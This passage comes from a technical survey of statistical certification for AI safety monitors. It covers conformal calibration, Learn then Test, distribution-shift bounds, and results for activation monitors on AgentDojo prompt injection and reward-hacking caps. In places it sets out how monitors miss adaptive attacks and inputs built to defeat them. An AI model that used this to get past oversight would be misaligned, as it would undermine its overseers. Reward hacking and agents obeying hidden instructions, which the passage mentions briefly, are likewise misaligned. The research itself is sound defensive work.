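The calibration used 1,000 held-out examples per dataset, of which 79% to 86% were safe. With 860 safe examples and α = 5%, the rule may fire on up to 42 of them. The true firing rate on safe inputs then follows a Beta distribution and falls between about 3.8% and 6.2% in 90% of such calibrations. Certifying with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 5% would allow only 32 firings.

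Einbinder and colleagues find that the measured rate of unnecessary interventions stays close to α across the full range of α. The next table shows the share of safe responses on two prompt sets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Each figure has a standard error of roughly two percentage points.

| Limit on unnecessary interventions | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
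| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

At the 5% limit, the rule made no measurable difference to safety. A clear gain on both datasets required a limit of 45%, at which the rule may alter nearly half of the responses that were already safe. An alteration can be slight, since the rule swaps one token for another that the model might have chosen anyway, but it can also make a safe response unsafe, as happened in one of the printed examples for the 5% limit.

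The weak result at 5% may come from taking a minimum over the whole response. Averaged over a quarter of the response, the probe's estimates separated safe from unsafe responses with an AUROC of 0.94 or more. But a single low estimate triggers the rule, so a threshold that avoids triggering on 95% of safe responses has to be lower than even the brief dips in those responses.

A response counts as "safe" here if a language model judged it safe. That model agreed with the researchers on 256 of 280 responses. If a judge wrongly rejects 8% of safe responses, the calibration set excludes them, and the rule could fire on all of them without violating the theorem.

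### Overall rates and subgroups

All these guarantees apply to the population of harmless units as a whole. In the invented mix of topics above, the overall firing rate at calibration was 0.52%, so a certificate for a 1% limit would be correct. Yet the rule fired on 12% of requests about personal problems, which made up 2% of the calibration distribution.

A guarantee for every topic requires a sample from each one. To certify a limit of 1% on all three topics, with 95% confidence that all three claims hold, the developer needs 408 harmless units per topic (δ is divided by three). A random sample would need about 20,400 units to contain that many on personal problems, so sampling each topic separately requires far fewer units. If the system can recognise the topic while it runs, the developer can also set a different threshold for each topic.

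Even this protects only the groups that someone has defined. Gao makes no claim about separate groups of AgentDojo tasks, because several groups had too few examples for calibration.

### Certifying harm with Learn then Test

A developer may want to limit the harm that occurs while the rule is running, which is closer to what users care about than the firing rate. Conformal risk control can't do this directly, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and harm can rise. For example, a cap that edits more tokens might prevent one harmful answer and cause another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the developer sets.

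*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two fixes for non-monotone losses. The first replaces each unit's loss at threshold t with its worst loss at t or any stricter threshold. This preserves the guarantee for finite samples, but the developer has to run the model at every threshold for every unit, and the resulting rule can be very cautious. The second does the same to the average loss across units. The resulting rule is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many calibration units.

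Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the condition altogether by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each, the hypothesis to reject is that its risk exceeds α.
2. Compute a p-value for each setting, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the risk were only just above α.
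3. Apply a correction for multiple tests, and keep every setting whose hypothesis is rejected.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting on the final list has a risk of at most α. The developer can therefore use the same data to choose any of them, for example the one that preserves the most ability.

Meek and colleagues didn't run such a test, but their caps on reward hacking make a good worked example. Suppose the aim is a hacking rate of at most 10%, with δ = 5%. The p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number of hacks or fewer in 60 runs if the true rate were 10%.

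| Cap threshold | Hacks in 60 runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | 0 | 0.002 |
| −12 | 0 | 0.002 |
| −8 | 2 | 0.053 |
| −4 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.61 |

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, so a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 0.01. Only −16 and −12 pass. Fixed-sequence testing instead tests the settings in an order chosen in advance, here from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It also accepts −16 and −12, then stops because −8 fails.

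If both runs on each of the 30 tasks always ended the same way, the test would have only 30 independent results, and the two corrections would give different answers. No hacks in 30 results has a p-value of 0.042, so fixed-sequence testing would still certify −16 and −12, while Bonferroni would certify nothing. With either correction, a certificate covers only impossible coding tasks like the ones in the test.

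An average harm rate treats all harmful answers alike, which hides the rare ones that are much worse than the rest. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead limit the average human rating of the worst few percent of outcomes. They generate several candidate responses to each prompt, discard those that an automatic scorer rates above a threshold, and use human ratings of a calibration set to choose the threshold. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the automatic scorer is. The paper claims a finite-sample guarantee, but its main theorem proves the guarantee only as the number of prompts goes to infinity. This limitation matters because a sample of ordinary size contains few of the worst outcomes.

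### Choosing on the calibration data

A developer usually has several rules to choose from, since there may be 20 layers, several ways to train the probe and a dozen thresholds. Suppose the developer computes a certified threshold for a probe at each of 20 layers, then deploys the one that catches the most harmful units. Each certificate had a 5% chance of being wrong, but choosing this way favours the wrong ones. If harmless units happened to score low at one layer in this sample, that layer's threshold will be too low, and a lower threshold catches more harmful units.

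*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives 1 − (1 − δ)^N as the chance of at least one error in N independent tests of false claims, each at level δ. For 20 tests at 5%, this is 64%. Layers of the same model have related scores, so the real chance is probably lower, but the developer can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Choosing among thresholds for a single score is less of a problem. If the rank certificate holds at some threshold, every higher threshold has a lower false firing rate, so the developer can pick any of them after looking at the data. The certificate no longer holds if the developer picks a lower one.

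One repair is to split the data. The developer trains the probe and chooses the layer on one part, then uses the other only to set the threshold. Tong and colleagues' algorithm splits the harmless sample this way, training the score on one half and setting the threshold on the other. The held-out half can be used for only one test. Changing the probe because the rule misses too much, then recalibrating on the same units, counts as a second test.

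The other repair is to correct for the number of candidates. The required sample size grows slowly with that number because it depends on the logarithm of δ. For a false firing limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the minimum rises from 299 harmless units for one candidate to 597 for 20 and 986 for 1,000. The correction has to count every candidate the developer could have chosen, including those dropped early because they looked bad on the calibration data.

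Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, try to do without either repair. Their method learns a monitor for coding agents from simple conditions, such as a failed tool call after a repeated action, and calibrates it on the same runs. In place of a separate sample, the proof assumes that leaving out one run would hardly change the learned monitor. Whether that is true depends on the learning method and the data, whereas a developer can guarantee a split by keeping the files apart. In their experiment the monitor saved 34% of the tokens, and it interrupted 13.64% of the runs that needed no intervention. (Three out of 22 gives exactly that figure, so it may rest on very few runs.)

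### Why misses are harder to certify

The same formulas apply to the miss rate, with harmful units in place of harmless ones. To certify a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 29 independent harmful units and a rule that catches all of them. If the rule misses one, the developer needs 46.

Even a good rule often fails this test. A rule with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 harmful units. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 200 harmful units, of which the rule may miss up to 12.

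Finding harmful conversations takes the most work. If harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample needs about 290,000 conversations to contain 29 harmful ones on average, and about 384,000 to contain that many with 95% probability. Someone has to label them all. In the sample of 290,000, a labeller who wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful would produce about 290 false cases alongside the 29 real ones, so every positive label needs a careful second check.

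Reviewing only the conversations that the rule flagged would save most of the labour, but it can't reveal any misses. Any search that favours high scores has a similar problem, because misses have low scores. A developer can sample high-scoring conversations more heavily and reweight the results, but still has to review many low-scoring ones.

At this rarity, certifying total harm takes about a tenth as many conversations as certifying the miss rate. If reviewers find no harm in 29,956 random conversations with the rule running, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. As with any claim about total harm, the developer also has to state the harm rate without the rule.

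Tong and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty from outside AI, using data on political violence in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a state-led mass killing. The error to limit was failing to flag one of those 60. They used half of the 60 for training, which left 30 to set the threshold, one more than the minimum for a 10% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. They suggest a looser limit of 20% at 90% confidence for analysts who can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations.

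### Synthetic harmful cases

Developers therefore usually write harmful requests themselves, take them from public collections or have a language model generate them. This makes 29 harmful units easy to get and 4,050 nearly as easy; Lee and colleagues generated that many for CAST. The resulting certificate is valid for the process that produced the requests. Applying it to real misuse requires assuming that the rule misses real harmful requests no more often than synthetic ones.

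The calibration data can't support this assumption, because they contain no real cases. The synthetic requests only need to be at least as hard to catch as the real ones, and red-teamers who work hard to evade the rule may achieve that. Requests written by a language model seem less likely to be that hard to catch, since they tend to state their harmful purpose plainly, while a real attacker has a reason to hide it.

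If the assumption fails for even some requests, the true miss rate can be well above the certified bound. Suppose 80% of real harmful requests resemble the synthetic ones, for which the miss rate is at most 10%, and nothing is known about the other 20%. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%. Requests unlike the known ones can matter in practice. On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped all of the known attacks, but more than half of the adaptive ones succeeded.

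Counting synthetic cases also overstates how many independent tests they provide. Thousands of requests that come from 45 categories and a single prompt template share most of their features, so a rule that catches one will probably catch similar ones. If attackers choose among methods rather than wordings, the natural unit to count is the attack method. The BarrierSteer experiments include nine known attacks, and for a rule that stops all nine, the lowest miss rate that can be certified at 95% confidence is 28%.

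## How far a guarantee carries to different inputs

A certificate from test data covers only the distribution that the calibration units came from. Timans, Verma and colleagues point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) that the standard methods compute a threshold once and use it indefinitely, which assumes that the distribution never changes. If deployment inputs could be anything, a rule that fires on 1% of calibration units could fire on every deployment unit. Extending the guarantee to deployment inputs therefore requires an assumption about how much the distribution changes, and the resulting guarantee depends on how one measures that change.

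### Three bounds on the deployment rate

Let r be the probability that the rule fires on a calibration unit and r′ the probability that it fires on a deployment unit. (For the false firing rate, both distributions contain only harmless units. For the miss rate, they contain only harmful ones, and the event is that the rule does not fire.)

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance, TV, between the two distributions. No event's probability can differ by more than TV, and firing is an event, so

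r′ ≤ r + TV.

This bound holds for any rule, but a stricter threshold hardly improves it. If the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is 5%, a rule certified to fire on at most 0.01% of test units could still fire on about 5% of deployment units.

The second bound uses the density ratio w(x), which is how many times more likely an input x is in deployment than in calibration. If w never exceeds some number B, then every set of inputs is at most B times as likely in deployment. That includes the set on which the rule fires, so

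r′ ≤ B·r.

Here a stricter threshold helps in full proportion. The weakness is that the most over-represented kind of input determines B, even if the rule never fires on it.

The third bound uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the variance of w over calibration inputs. Let F be 1 when the rule fires and 0 otherwise. Over calibration inputs, w averages 1, F averages r, and the product w·F averages r′. It follows that

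r′ − r = E[(w − 1)(F − r)],

which is the covariance between the density ratio and firing. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, here √χ² and √(r(1 − r)), so

r′ ≤ r + √(χ² · r(1 − r)).

A stricter threshold also tightens this bound, but the second term shrinks only with the square root of r, so dividing r by 100 divides that term by about 10.

A developer doesn't know r exactly but can use the certified limit in its place, because each bound increases with r (up to at least 50%).

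### How tight they are

The table shows the bounds for two earlier examples: the bell curve of scores, with its mean raised by different amounts, and the invented mix of three topics.

| Change | Calibration rate | True deployment rate | χ² bound | TV bound | Density-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up by 0.5 | 1% | 3.4% | 6.3% | 21% | none |
| Mean up by 1 | 1% | 9.2% | 14% | 39% | none |
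| Mean up by 2 | 1% | 37% | 74% | 69% | none |
| New mix of topics | 0.52% | 3.8% | 15% | 31% | 7.8% |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the chi-squared bound is about one and a half times the true rate. The total variation bound is 39% because it has to hold for every rule, including the worst one, which fires on exactly the scores that became more common (here, those above 0.5). The shift can't raise the firing rate of a rule that fires only above 2.33 by that much.

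The density ratio gives no bound for the bell curve because w = e^(s − 1/2) grows without limit as the score s rises. It gives the best of the three bounds for the mix of topics, where personal problems went from 2% to 30% of inputs, so B = 30/2 = 15. The rule also fires most on personal problems.

When w has no upper limit, the density-ratio bound still works with a cut-off. For any cut-off B, assuming the worst about inputs with w above B and applying the bound to the rest gives r′ ≤ B·r + P(w > B), where the probability is taken in deployment. For a shift of one standard deviation and B = 9, the bound is 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%, slightly better than the chi-squared bound. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) also clips the density ratio and gives a certified way to choose the clipping level.

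The bounds also give the calibration rate a developer must certify to meet a target deployment rate. Suppose the target is at most 1% and the developer wants to allow for a shift of one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, certifying a calibration rate of 0.044% is enough. At 95% confidence, this takes at least 6,800 harmless units, compared with 299 if there were no shift. A developer who assumes only the value of χ² has to certify 0.0058%, which takes about 52,000 units. No sample is large enough with the total variation bound, because the total variation distance alone is 38%.

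### Scores, inputs and harm

The firing rate depends only on the distribution of the score, because the score alone decides whether the rule fires. A developer can therefore compute TV or χ² between the test scores and the deployment scores and ignore the other 4,095 dimensions of the activation.

A shift in the inputs can change the distribution of scores far less than it changes the distribution of full activations. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has an independent normal distribution, and each mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations. A score along a randomly chosen direction typically moves by about 0.1 standard deviations too, and its firing rate rises from 1% to 1.3%. The full activations, however, move by 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4 standard deviations, so the total variation distance between them is 99.9% and χ² is about 6 × 10¹⁷. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès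 and colleagues, 2022) makes the same observation about prediction errors, noting that the distance between scores is never larger than the distance between the full data and is often much smaller.

A developer who has a sample of deployment scores can measure the firing rate directly, without a bound or labels, by counting how many scores exceed the threshold. The bounds are useful before deployment, when no such sample exists, and for claims that require labels.

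The main such claim is about the harm rate, which depends on how often harm occurs at each score as well as on how common each score is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the angel and demon from the earlier example produce the same distribution of scores, but 1% of the angel's answers are harmful and 9% of the demon's are. If calibration has equal numbers of each, the harm rate is 5%. If every deployment user asks for a demon, it rises to 9%. The score distribution hasn't changed, so TV and χ² between the calibration and deployment scores are zero, and a bound computed from them would wrongly give 5%.

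To apply a harm rate measured on test inputs to deployment inputs, one usually assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of each input changes but its probability of harm stays the same. This is plausible if "input" means the full text that the model reads, because a frozen model with a fixed rule gives the same distribution of answers to the same text, whoever sent it, though whether an answer does harm can still depend on who receives it. But full texts are so high-dimensional that the bounds are useless, as in the example with 4,096 coordinates. If "input" means the score, the distances between the test and deployment distributions are small and easy to estimate, but the assumption fails when harmful inputs replace harmless ones with the same score.

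*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also treats label shift, where the frequency of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. If the classes are harmful and harmless, this is the earlier case in which π changes and the error rates stay the same.

### Weighting the calibration data

The three bounds allow for the worst way in which a shift of a given size could affect the rule. If the developer knows the density ratio itself, it is possible to correct for the shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this while keeping a guarantee for finite samples. Applied to false firings, with a limit α, their method has three steps:

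1. Give each harmless calibration unit the weight w(xᵢ), and give the new unit the weight w(x).
2. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the calibration units scoring above it, together with the new unit, hold at most α of the weight.

With equal weights, this is the conformal procedure from the previous section. The proof is also the same, except that the n + 1 units are no longer equally likely to be the one from deployment. Each unit's probability is proportional to its density ratio, which is why the method weights by w.

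Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA wing sections. They predicted the noise from five variables and calibrated intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary calibration achieved 90.2% coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data. When they resampled the test set to favour certain measurements, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the true density ratio brought it back to 90.8%.

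#### Effective sample size

The coverage varied more between splits with weighting than without, because a few heavily weighted units determine most of the result. A common rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted units that would be as informative:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For a large sample, the effective sample size is about n/(1 + χ²). A shift of one standard deviation has 1 + χ² = e ≈ 2.72, so 300 calibration units give an effective sample size of about 110. Without a shift, 300 units are just enough for a 1% certificate at 95% confidence. With 110, the lowest limit one can certify is 2.7%.

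In the wing experiment, the rule of thumb worked well for an error rate of 10%. Ordinary calibration with n_eff units had almost exactly the same spread as weighted calibration with the full sample. But the rule overstates the effective sample size for rare events. After the one-standard-deviation shift, a firing rate of 1% requires a threshold of 3.33. Only 0.044% of calibration scores are that high, so a sample of 300 has a 12% chance of containing any. For estimating the firing rate at that threshold, the 300 weighted units are equivalent to about 12 ordinary ones, not the 110 that the rule gives.

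Weighted conformal prediction is still valid here, but only because the rule never fires. The 300 weights add up to about 300, so a new unit with a weight above 3 makes up more than 1% of the total, and no finite threshold satisfies step 3. This happens for every score above about 1.6. For lower scores, a finite threshold exists but is far above the scores themselves. The rule would need several thousand calibration units before it fired on anything.

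The threshold in step 3 also depends on the new unit's weight, but a threshold rule needs one fixed t. If there is a largest possible weight B, a developer can get a fixed threshold by using B for every new unit. The guarantee still holds with this higher threshold.

#### For the threshold in hand

Like ordinary conformal prediction, the weighted version guarantees coverage on average over many calibration samples. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the smaller effective sample makes coverage more variable, so any one threshold's coverage is likely to be further from the average than it would be without a shift. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies guarantees for the one calibration sample the developer has, again for a known density ratio.

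How much calibration data such a guarantee needs depends on where the ratio of deployment density to calibration density is large. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. For the ratios to average to 1, the region must hold about 0.05% of calibration inputs and 1% of deployment inputs. A bound that scales with the largest ratio effectively makes the calibration set 21 times smaller, while the rule of thumb for the effective sample size reduces it by only a sixth. The larger reduction is right if the rule fires exactly in that region, because its firing rate then rises 21-fold, but the shift hardly matters if the rule fires elsewhere.

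### Estimating the density ratio

In practice nobody knows the density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of coming from deployment, the weight is

ŵ = p̂ / (1 − p̂).

A constant factor in ŵ doesn't matter, because step 2 divides it out. The classifier needs deployment inputs but no harm labels. On the wing data, logistic regression and a random forest both gave 91.0% coverage.

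That problem had only five input variables, and the logistic regression had exactly the right form for the shift that Tibshirani and colleagues had created. Even so, in about 2% of cases the random forest gave a probability of 1 that an input came from deployment, which makes the weight infinite. The researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Activations with 4,096 entries make this much worse. A linear classifier can perfectly separate any two groups of up to 4,097 such vectors in total, even if both groups come from the same distribution, as long as the vectors are in general position. The estimated weights would then all be near zero or infinity and would reflect only which sample each activation came from. Restricting the classifier helps, but if the two distributions are as far apart as in the earlier example, even the correct weights typically leave an effective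 sample size of only a few out of thousands.

Tibshirani and colleagues say that ratios of high-dimensional densities are difficult to estimate, and suggest a way to avoid estimating them. If only the distribution of some simple variable changes, and inputs with the same value of that variable are distributed as before, then the density ratio of that variable is enough. In the invented mix, the variable is the topic, and the weights are 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for programming, 1.07 for writing and 15 for personal problems. These are easy to estimate by counting topics. The difficulty is in justifying the assumption that inputs within each topic are distributed as before, since deployment users may also ask about their personal problems in a different way.

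### When the shift is unknown

A developer who can't estimate the density ratio may still know which calibration units are most relevant, for instance the most recent ones. Barber and colleagues let the developer give each calibration unit any weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, as long as the weights are fixed before seeing the data. They then study how far coverage can fall below its target, a shortfall they call the coverage gap. For a threshold rule, this gap is how far the expected false firing rate can rise above α.

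Let Z be the sequence of calibration units followed by the new unit, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with unit i and the new unit swapped. If the data are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing. Otherwise

gap ≤ (w₁·TV(Z, Z¹) + … + wₙ·TV(Z, Zⁿ)) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the units are independent, each TV in this formula is at most twice the distance between the distributions of unit i and the new unit. The bound holds for any kind of shift, including a change in the relation between input and harm, but the distances must then include that change.

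The formula is of little help if all calibration units come from one distribution and the new unit from another. For the one-standard-deviation shift, with equal weights, it gives a gap of 52 percentage points, compared with 38 from adding the total variation (TV) distance to the rate. It is better suited to gradual drift. Suppose a developer has 5,000 calibration units in order of time, and the distribution moves by a TV distance of at most 0.002% from one unit to the next. With equal weights, the gap can be as large as 10 percentage points. If each unit instead gets 0.995 times the weight of the next more recent one, the gap is at most 0.8 points, so a target of 1% becomes a guarantee of 1.8%. However, these weights add up to only 199, so the threshold depends mainly on the last few hundred units.

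*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which builds on this bound, likewise suggests giving more weight to recent observations in a time series. Barber and colleagues showed that on records of electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for long stretches, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

The weights of Tibshirani and colleagues correct a known shift completely, but wrong density ratios can invalidate the guarantee even when nothing has shifted. Fixed weights keep the guarantee intact if the data are exchangeable, and they limit how much it weakens if the drift is slow. But the 0.002% in the example is an assumption, and a developer has little to base it on because small changes in distribution are hard to detect in a sample.

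### When to refuse

All these methods can return a threshold that is valid but useless, like the weighted rule that never fires. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by setting two requirements for a system that answers some questions automatically and skips the rest. At most a share α of its answers may be wrong, and it must answer at least a share β of the questions. The same requirements can apply to an alarm. At most a share α of the units it lets through may be harmful, and it must let through at least a share β of all units. Without the second requirement, an alarm that stops nearly everything would qualify.

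Their procedure returns either a threshold that meets both requirements or a refusal. It uses labelled calibration data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and works as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a list of thresholds and divide the inputs into K cells. Assume that the density ratio is constant within each cell and never exceeds a known B.
2. Estimate each cell's density ratio by comparing how often calibration and deployment inputs fall into it.
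3. For each threshold, compute an upper confidence limit on the weighted error, with an extra margin for mistakes in the estimated ratios.
4. Compute a lower confidence limit on the share of deployment questions answered, which needs neither labels nor weights.
5. Certify a threshold that passes both tests. If there is none, refuse and report which test failed.

#### The simulated tests

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure and several others at least 1,000 times on each of 1,024 simulated settings. The last column gives the number of settings where a method broke the two requirements significantly more often than the permitted 5% of runs.

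| Method | Settings with a certificate | Settings with significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| True density ratio known | 583 | 0 |
| Density ratio estimated by cell | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| No minimum share of answers | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |

The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues guarantees an average error rate, not these two requirements, so the failures in the third row don't contradict it. They show what goes wrong when someone treats that guarantee as a certificate for the answered questions.

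Certification requires many more samples when the density ratio is unknown. In one setting, the procedure always certified with 16,384 samples when it had the true ratio, but needed 1,048,576 when it had to estimate the ratio. Liu and colleagues caution that the two versions also differ in other details, so estimation may not account for the whole factor of 64. The number of samples needed also rises with the number of cells. With about a million samples, the procedure certified every time with 4 cells, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16 or more. Using fewer cells therefore reduces the number of samples needed, but it also makes the assumption of a constant ratio within each cell less plausible. When the researchers deliberately broke that assumption, the procedure issued false certificates without warning.

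In one family of simulated problems, the number of samples needed had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the usual effective sample size, but 0.94 with a version computed only over the inputs that the system answers. The evidence from a second family was less clear. The first family's result fits the bell-curve example, where 300 units had a nominal effective sample size of 110 but only 12 at the threshold.

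#### The test on real questions

Liu and colleagues tested a real shift by calibrating on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and deploying on NewsQA, a set about news stories. They required at most 10% wrong answers and at least 60% of questions answered. The procedure refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Refusing to certify was apparently right. Using the NewsQA labels, Liu and colleagues estimated that Llama could answer only 5% of the questions, and DeepSeek 21%, before more than 10% of the answers were wrong. The method that treats estimates as exact issued a certificate in 99.9% of the Llama runs, and 28% of the answers it certified were wrong. But a procedure that always refuses would have done equally well on this test, and they have no real example where their procedure certifies anything.

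Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple check for such hopeless cases. If a share μ of deployment units is harmful, and at most a share α of the units that pass may be, the rule has to fire on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all units, even if it never fires on a harmless one. Suppose α is 0.1%. When harmful units rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, the minimum firing rate rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, and no recalibration can avoid this. Kotte also took thresholds calibrated on one dataset and used them on another, for tasks such as finding names in a text. The models' error rates on the new data were above the target before any filtering, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. (These thresholds were on measures of the model's confidence, not on activations.)

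#### Why a limit on the ratio is not enough

Some assumption like the one about cells is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if a developer knows only that the density ratio is at most B, for any B of 2 or more, there are requirements that no procedure can reliably certify, however much data it has.

The proof divides part of the input space into many pairs of tiny regions. In each pair, one region has a high error rate, say 75%, and the other a low one, say 25%. Deployment inputs fall three times as often in one region of each pair as in the other. The deployment error rate is 62.5% if the more common region is always the one with the high error rate, and 37.5% if it is always the other. Labelled calibration data can show which region has the high error rate, and deployment inputs can show which is more common, but linking the two facts requires both kinds of data from the same pair.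 For any sample size, the regions can be made so small that this almost never happens. The two cases then look the same in the data, although only the second meets a 50% limit on the error rate.

This is a worst case, and harm in a real model probably varies more smoothly. But smoothness is an assumption that the certificate has to include. The argument applies only to harm, because unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to estimate how often the rule fires, however irregular the density ratio is.

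### Inputs the calibration set could not contain

So far we have assumed that every deployment input could also have occurred in calibration, if only rarely. Now suppose that a share q of deployment inputs are of kinds the calibration distribution never produces. This could happen because the model has gained a tool, or because users ask about an event that happened after calibration.

The density ratio is infinite for these inputs, so the density-ratio and chi-squared bounds give no guarantee. Total variation still gives a bound, but the distance is at least q. Weighting can't help, because there are no matching calibration units to weight more heavily. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore assume that anything possible in deployment is also possible in calibration. *KMM-CP* (2026), a more recent method for estimating the weights, describes the same assumption.

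If a fraction q of deployment inputs are new and the harm rate on familiar inputs is h, the total harm rate is between (1 − q)h, when none of the new inputs end in harm, and (1 − q)h + q, when all of them do. The labelled data are the same in both cases, so no method can narrow this range using those data alone. With h = 0.1% and q = 2%, the range is about 0.1% to 2.1%.

A rule can reduce the risk by firing on unfamiliar inputs, but only up to its permitted firing rate. Liu and colleagues work out where this stops being enough. If a share of new inputs greater than

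1 − (1 − α)β

arrives in deployment, any certificate is false in at least one case that fits the data. For their own requirements, the limit is 46%. For an alarm that may stop 1% of units, and may let harm through in 1% of the rest, it is just under 2%. Stopping 1% of all units removes half of the new inputs, and if the remaining half are all harmful, they use up the whole allowance.

Inputs that could have appeared in the calibration sample but didn't are almost as much of a problem as entirely new ones. A topic that makes up one in 10,000 calibration inputs is absent from about 90% of samples of 1,000. Its density ratio is finite, but a sample that misses it contains no labels for it. If that topic grows to 2% of deployment inputs, the developer knows no more about its harm rate than if it were new. The remedy in both cases is to notice the missing kind of input, then collect and label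 examples of it.

None of these bounds cover inputs chosen to defeat a rule, because such inputs can differ from the calibration distribution by any amount.

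## What was measured when the inputs changed

Experiments use two designs to study how much a rule's error rates change under a real shift in inputs. Some keep the threshold chosen on the old inputs and count errors on the new ones. Others choose a new threshold for the new inputs, which tests only whether the score still separates harmful units from harmless ones.

### Activation monitors on four benchmarks

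Using the first design, Gao trained a monitor for each of four benchmarks, set its thresholds by rank on separate calibration data, and then ran it once on the test data. The limits on false firings were 5% and 10%, each at 95% confidence. The high-stakes prompts come from McKenzie and colleagues (2025), who studied how to detect such prompts with probes. The table gives the results for monitors that used activations alone.

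| What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration units | False firings, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False firings, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt is high-stakes | 69 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | 372 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| An agent will obey a hidden instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| An agent will fail a task on a website | 23 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

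Before the test, Gao required a useful monitor to catch at least 80% of the positive cases at both limits. None did, for reasons that differed by benchmark. On the website tasks, there was too little calibration data to set a threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.87. On the other three benchmarks, a threshold could be set, but either the highest scores didn't separate the two groups well enough or the threshold didn't transfer well enough to the test cases.

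#### A threshold that did not transfer

The AgentDojo threshold failed even though no one deliberately changed the distribution. Calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark and the same agent, Qwen2.5-7B, but involved different user tasks. The monitor reads the activation at the last token of the first request after a tool returns the attacker's text, before the agent acts.

At the 10% setting, the certificate put the true rate of false firings below 8.9% with 95% confidence. The rule fired on 14 of 75 harmless test cases. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. Without a shift, one would expect about four firings, and Gao calculates a 0.17% probability of 14 or more.

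That calculation treats the cases as independent. AgentDojo pairs the same user task with several attacks, and cases that share a task probably get similar scores. The 14 firings may therefore come from a few unusual tasks, which would make such a result more likely than 0.17%. This would hardly help a developer, because the calibration cases would be dependent in the same way and the certificate would have been too optimistic from the start.

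The scores were also tightly bunched, so a small move of the threshold takes the rule from almost never firing to firing on nearly a fifth of harmless cases. The 5% threshold was the second-highest calibration score, and no harmless test case exceeded it. All 14 false firings at the looser setting therefore lie between the second-highest and fifth-highest calibration scores, as do 18 of the 38 harmful cases. A case can count in both groups because the agent attempted each one ten times and sometimes obeyed the attacker in only some attempts.

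The activations did not cause the poor transfer, since a monitor that used only the visible text also fired too often, on 15 of the 75 harmless cases at its own 10% threshold. The number of attempts counted per case mattered more. When Gao counted only the first one, three or five attempts and set new thresholds, the text monitor and a combined monitor fired on between 9% and 13% of harmless cases. With all ten attempts, both fired on 20%.

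#### Poor separation among the highest scores

A second AgentDojo monitor averaged the activations over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at its 5% threshold. At its 10% threshold, it caught four, with no false firings.

A small example shows how a high AUROC can go with such poor detection. Suppose 10 of 100 harmless units score higher than every harmful unit, and the other 90 score lower than every harmful unit. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that fires on fewer than 10% of the harmless units catches nothing. (The two AgentDojo figures also count different things, since the AUROC compares single attempts and the 38 are cases.)

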